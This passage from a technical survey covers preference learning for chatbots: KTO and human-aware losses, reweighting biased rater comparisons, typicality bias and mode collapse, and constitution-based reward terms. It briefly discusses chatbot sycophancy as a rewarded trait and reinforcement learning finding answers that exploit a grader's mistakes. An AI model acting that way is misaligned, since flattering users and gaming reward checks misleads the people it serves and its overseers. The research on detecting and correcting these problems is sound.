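Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call *human-aware losses*. A loss belongs to this family if it depends on a non-decreasing function of the reward minus a reference point. They prove that the family includes DPO, whose reference point is the rejected answer, and the clipped loss used in many online methods. In their tests on seven models, two losses from the family did at least as well as two from outside it, and significantly better on models with 13 billion parameters or more.

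That comparison is weak evidence that imitating human bias helps, because it covers only two methods on each side and they differ in many other ways. The definition is also too broad to require any particular bias, since a curve can qualify without loss aversion or the bends that prospect theory predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a machine, and not to suggest that a simple formula fully captures human behaviour.

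KTO's own settings leave out loss aversion, prospect theory's best-known claim. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so good and bad answers have equal weight. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the recommended range corresponds to a λ between 0.67 and 1, so good answers count at least as much as bad ones. Counting bad answers double, the setting closest to the human estimate of 2.25, cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language, but they base this on what the developer wants to avoid rather than on how raters think.

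Other researchers use the weights in the same way. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) both set them to 1. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) combine comparisons of robot behaviour with a KTO-style loss for safe and unsafe labels. They link the weights to loss aversion, but set them from the number of examples of each kind and a ratio the developer chooses.

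The larger difficulty is that KTO defines gains and losses differently from prospect theory. In prospect theory, they are outcomes that the person choosing cares about, such as winning $100, whereas in KTO they are changes, which the rater never sees, in the probability that the chatbot gives an answer. KTO also treats each label as accurate, with no bias model for inferring preferences from labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles over money.

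KTO can also work without human ratings. The UltraFeedback ratings came from a model, and the code labels from running tests. In *Step-KTO* (2025), a program labels each solution to a maths problem by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Raters' loss aversion can't explain KTO's success on such labels, but a loss function that ignores examples that are very hard for the chatbot could help with labels from any source.

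Humanline's results have a similar explanation. Most of its gain comes from updating the reference model, and with clipping alone the chatbot does about as badly as with ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that the standard for judging a chatbot changes as it improves. But the best schedule depended on the task. Updating at every step worked well for following instructions but made training collapse in mathematics, where updating every 12 to 24 steps was best. The updates therefore seem to have more to do with keeping training stable than with human perception, especially in mathematics, where a program rather than a person checks the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter there because mathematical reasoning uses language.

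A better test would be to measure individual raters' loss aversion and probability weighting, train a chatbot with each rater's values, and see whether raters prefer the chatbot trained with their own. Neither group has done this, though Liu and colleagues ask whether γ should differ from person to person. Because it is impractical to measure how people perceive so many possible answers, they accept the assumption that the curve for money also applies to text.

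Even if the test succeeded, the method would only produce answers that appeal to people with those biases. If raters who exaggerate a 1% risk approve of an answer that tells everyone to insure their laptop, KTO makes that answer more likely. Humanline adjusts the probabilities of the words in the answer, but it doesn't correct the raters' misjudgment of the 1% risk.

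## Correcting comparison data for known biases

A company can also try to correct its raters' misjudgment of a 1% risk while learning from their comparisons. It can give suspect comparisons less weight, model the bias as a separate term in the reward function and then remove that term, or change what raters know before they choose. These methods all add some knowledge of the bias to comparison learning, but with any of them the company can mistake a real preference for an error.

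### Discounting suspect comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula usually has one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.98 for a comparison with D = 0.1 and 0.018 for one with D = 0.9. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each comparison's β multiplies its reward difference.

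Suppose four people answer the question about Linda and three make the usual mistake. With β at 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward difference is ln 3, or 1.1, in favour of the wrong answer. If the three mistaken choices get a β of 0.018 and the correct one gets 0.98, the best fit is a difference of about 3.6 in favour of the correct answer. In general, the answer whose supporters have the higher total β gets the higher fitted reward, so one choice with a β of 0.98 can outweigh up to 54 with a β of 0.018. Lowering everyone's β from 1 to 0.1 doesn't correct the error, because the fit still favours the majority's answer and the difference becomes ten times as large.

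To test the method, Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They turned each into a pair, with one correct answer and one that a biased person would choose. They also simulated the raters, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. A small language model judged which answer in each pair was more biased. For some biases its judgments were systematically backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to find and reverse them. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train a chatbot:

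| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **None** | 42.4% |
| **Same β for every comparison** | about 1.7% |
| **β set by the judge** | 67.6% |

With a fixed β, equal numbers of biased and correct labels cancel out, and the chatbot got 47.9% right. Setting β with the judge raised this to 82.7%. With five biased labels for every correct one, the chatbot still got 53.5% right when the judge set β.

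In this experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β changes sharply when D is near 0.4. Its values at D = 0.35 and D = 0.45 differ by a factor of 4.5. With k = 10 the factor would be only 1.6, too small to outweigh a three-to-one majority. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using pairs whose correct answers they knew, so a company without such pairs would set them less reliably.

The gains also depended on how often the judge was right. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that its helpful changes to β were still larger on average than its harmful ones. But they didn't train a chatbot on the noisier scores,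 and slightly helpful changes aren't enough against a majority of three to one. An analyst should test the judge on each bias separately, and keep β fixed where the judge does little better than chance.

The judge has to assess the answer that the person chose, not just the question. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, Horter and colleagues also tried a β that depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. Everyone who answered a question had the same β, so the majority answer still won. The chatbot got 9.4% right, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1 and 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer. Discounting the whole Linda question also discounts the labels from people who get it right, which are especially useful.

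The experiments show that a good judge can make a dataset useful even when most of its labels are wrong, but they don't show how much the raters contributed. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random βs, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's choices. If such a model did equally well, the company wouldn't need the raters' labels on these questions. Real raters may also fail to supply the one correct label in four. If everyone gets a question wrong, a low β slows the learning, but the reward model still moves towards the mistake because nobody chose the correct answer.

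*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's errors on different parts of a benchmark. It uses these estimates to find weights that would reduce the bias, then retrains the model with them. This requires a benchmark that reveals the bias, but no judge to assess each comparison.

Deleting suspect comparisons is simpler but risky. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test on raters' preference for lists, emojis and bold text. Removing every training example with this bias only partly corrected the reward model and substantially lowered its score on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. A similar drop after discounting is a sign that the suspect comparisons also contained useful information.

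### Giving the bias its own term

An analyst can instead keep every comparison at full weight and estimate how much the bias adds to an answer's reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, do this for *typicality bias*, the tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They write the reward that explains people's choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln π_ref(y | x)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in comparisons. The reference model's log-probability measures how typical the answer is, and α measures how much raters care about that.

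To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with one language model as the reference and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

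Training can amplify this preference. If the reward includes the typicality term, the ideal chatbot from the DPO derivation becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β_DPO) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β_DPO)

With α = 0.57 and β_DPO = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If two jokes are equally good and the reference model is twice as likely to tell the first as the second, the trained chatbot would be about 100 times as likely to tell the first. Zhang and colleagues use this effect to explain *mode collapse*, in which a chatbot gives almost the same answer every time.

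But the formula in this calculation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of 0.57 comes from the average log-probability per token. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the averages differ by only (ln 2)/20, or 0.035, and the trained chatbot would be 2.4 times as likely to tell the first one. So the estimate supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that typicality bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse by itself.

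An analyst could correct the reward model by subtracting α times the typicality measure from its scores before training the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work and instead change the prompt, asking the chatbot for several answers with their probabilities. This made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) does subtract such a term, for tasks where a program can check the answer. It lowers the reward of a correct answer in proportion to its log-probability under the original model. It leaves the reward of incorrect answers unchanged, because adjusting that too would favour unusual mistakes. A company that corrects for typicality in open-ended writing can't check answers this way, so it should look for answers that score well mainly because they are strange.

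It also isn't clear that α measures only a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so part of the 0.57 could be a sensible preference that the company should keep. An analyst can check this by adding clarity ratings to the regression and seeing whether α shrinks. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't match those pairs for correctness. The labels in one of the four came from GPT-4, so people's liking for the familiar can't have directly caused the preference there. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may learn to favour the style of model families that are common in their training data, which would also look like a preference for typical text.

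The company should also check whether its chatbot's answers vary too little before penalising typical text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models give answers that vary too much, and the penalty would make those worse.

### Rewards with many named terms

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, name every term in the reward function. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. A model scores each answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They estimated weights for the 89 items most relevant to their experiments, using rankings of answers that three open models produced with the constitution as a guide.

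The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference from Gemma's rankings without anyone noticing. The grader scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changes, the original answer was probably sycophantic.

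A developer can stop undesirable behaviour from directly earning a reward by changing its weight after fitting or by restricting the weight's sign during fitting, but the results can differ. Suppose the fitted weight on sycophancy is 0.5, and sycophancy scores rise by 0.6 for each extra point of warmth. If the developer fits both terms and then deletes the sycophancy term, the weight on warmth stays the same. If the developer restricts the sign during fitting, the weight on sycophancy stops at zero and the weight on warmth rises by roughly 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because warmth partly stands in for sycophancy. The reward can then still favour some sycophancy through warmth. With either method, discouraging sycophancy takes a negative weight, since a weight of zero only stops rewarding it.

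Gaebler and colleagues tested negative weights on sycophancy by asking chatbots to rate a text out of five after the user said they liked or disliked it. For all three models, the gap between the two ratings shrank as the penalty in the reward grew. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained even with a large penalty, partly because the grader sometimes misjudged which answer was more sycophantic. A version that restricted the signs of the weights gave similar results overall.

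Sometimes the list of terms blocks a bias that nobody has corrected. In another experiment, the researchers altered comparisons of job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. As the share of altered labels rose, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, even for films, which weren't in the training data. When the reward function used the named terms, the altered labels had little effect, even without sign restrictions. One term records whether the chatbot treats men and women differently, but none records which of them benefits, so the reward function cannot directly reward stereotypes.

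The same feature is a weakness when the list leaves out something people care about, because the reward can't express that either. The experiments also selected the best answers from fixed sets and trained the chatbots to imitate them. Reinforcement learning searches harder for high-scoring answers, and may find ones that exploit the grader's mistakes or gaps in the list. If scores keep rising but people don't think the answers are improving, such exploitation is a likely reason.

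A company with an ordinary reward model can try editing it without retraining, but editing methods usually require someone to name the bias in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead works out which attributes matter most in each new dataset and edits the model accordingly.

### Changing the raters' task

The methods so far try to repair choices that people have already made. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to make people choose in the way that the learner assumes. They worked with the delivery-van game in which Knox and colleagues had compared the total-reward and regret models, and tried three interventions:

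- **Showing the numbers:** People saw each clip's total reward or regret next to the video.
- **Training:** People learned to calculate one of the two, practised with feedback, and then had to choose by it.
- **Rewording the question:** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, compared with a control group. In an extra experiment, people trained on the van game and then compared clips from an unfamiliar space game.

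| Intervention | Total reward, control | Total reward, intervention | Regret, control | Regret, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Showing the numbers** | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| **Training** | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| **Training, then a new game** | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| **Rewording the question** | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect but isn't practical, because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training is practical and worked about as well within the same game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it had a clear effect only for total reward. For regret, people's choices already matched the rule fairly often, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random events, rewording didn't significantly move people towards either targeted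 rule, and one wording moved them towards the wrong one.

The first intervention had about 40 people in each group, and the others had 9 or 10. Each person gave dozens of answers, but the significance tests treat every answer as a separate observation, so they probably make the results of the smaller experiments look more certain than they are.

Closer agreement with the assumed rule didn't always improve the learned reward function. When people had been trained to choose by total reward, the learner recovered a good reward function from their comparisons less often than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem with total reward, since the clips rarely showed one van finishing before the other. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that did show this improved the results.

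Training can also suppress what people think. Those who learned the total-reward rule rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. After training, the researchers asked people which path had "the highest score so far", which is closer to arithmetic than to a preference. Fatigue was also a problem in the experiment with two games, where people who had learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at applying it. Low agreement or tiredness among raters is a reason to simplify the training or choose another rule.

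### What raters think the agent can do

A rater's choice can also depend on how well they expect a robot or chatbot to behave after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly, but not if it may swerve.

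Their model changes the regret formula. Leaving out discounting, it is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (S(A) − S(B)))

S(A) = Σ [Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)]

Q_b and V_b are expected total rewards, as in the regret model, but they are based on the behaviour the rater expects from the agent instead of perfect behaviour. If the rater expects perfect behaviour, S(A) is minus the regret and the two models agree.

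Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a state where the agent either wins or loses 10 points. A rater who expects the agent to win 90% of the time values the risky action at 8. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, the action is worth −2, and the rater's approval of it makes the agent worse. An analyst who knows what the rater expected can avoid mistaking that approval for a taste for risk.

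Dandekar and colleagues tested this on a grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs that cost 200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters assumed either that it never did or that it did so a certain share of the time. The table shows the trained agent's average score:

| Actual share of random moves | Raters expect no random moves | Raters expect the actual share |
|---|---|---|
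| **0%** | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| **10%** | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| **30%** | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| **50%** | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent helped only a little when it was very unreliable, and when it moved at random 10% of the time, they led to worse results than expecting perfection. Underestimating the agent could do more harm. It scored only 3.47 when it never moved at random but raters expected it to do so half the time. A company that isn't sure how good its agent will be therefore shouldn't simply tell raters to assume the worst.

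To test whether beliefs affect real people's comparisons, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person from each group at random, the chance that the crash viewer favoured caution more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

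Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations, or collecting comparisons during training and regularly showing raters how the agent currently behaves. Recent clips of the agent seem better when raters can't easily interpret a technical description. But a single striking video can mislead them, so the clips should show typical behaviour.

### What each method has to know in advance

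The methods require different knowledge, and they treat a real preference differently if the analyst has mistaken it for a bias:

| Method | What the analyst needs | What happens to a real preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount suspect comparisons** | A judge that can recognise the bias in a particular choice | It loses most of its influence |
| **Give the bias its own term** | A measure of the biased feature that is separate from quality | The analyst removes it, but can see its weight and restore it |
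| **Change the raters' task** | A rule that raters should follow | The data may never record it |
| **Model or correct raters' beliefs** | What raters expect, and how well the agent will really perform | It survives if only the beliefs were wrong |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that recommends insuring the laptop. A judge that attributes this preference to an exaggerated fear of rare losses might give those 60 choices a D of 0.9 and the other 40 a D of 0.1. The 60 then have a total β of about 1.1, against 39 for the others, so the recommendation loses. If half of the 60 were thinking of the week's work they would lose with the laptop, the company has given almost no weight to 30 people who had a good reason for their choice.

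If the company used a separate term for recommending protection against rare losses, it would see a weight of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It couldn't tell from this number how much of the weight comes from fear and how much from lost work, but it could remove half or all of the weight and change its mind later without collecting new data. Discounting is also reversible if the company keeps the original labels, but someone has to notice that the judge was wrong, which is hard to tell from the trained reward model.

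Horter and colleagues' experiments can't reveal this problem, because every question has an answthat the researchers treat as correct. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. That is a good defence for the Linda question but a weaker one for the laptop, because economists still disagree about whether that choice is a mistake.

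Before applying a correction, the company can return a sample of the suspect comparisons to the raters who made them. It could explain the costs, as an adviser might to the laptop's owner, and ask whether they would still choose the same reply. If most would, the company should weaken or drop the correction. The explanation should give the facts without saying which reply is right, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants often followed a rule they only partly agreed with.
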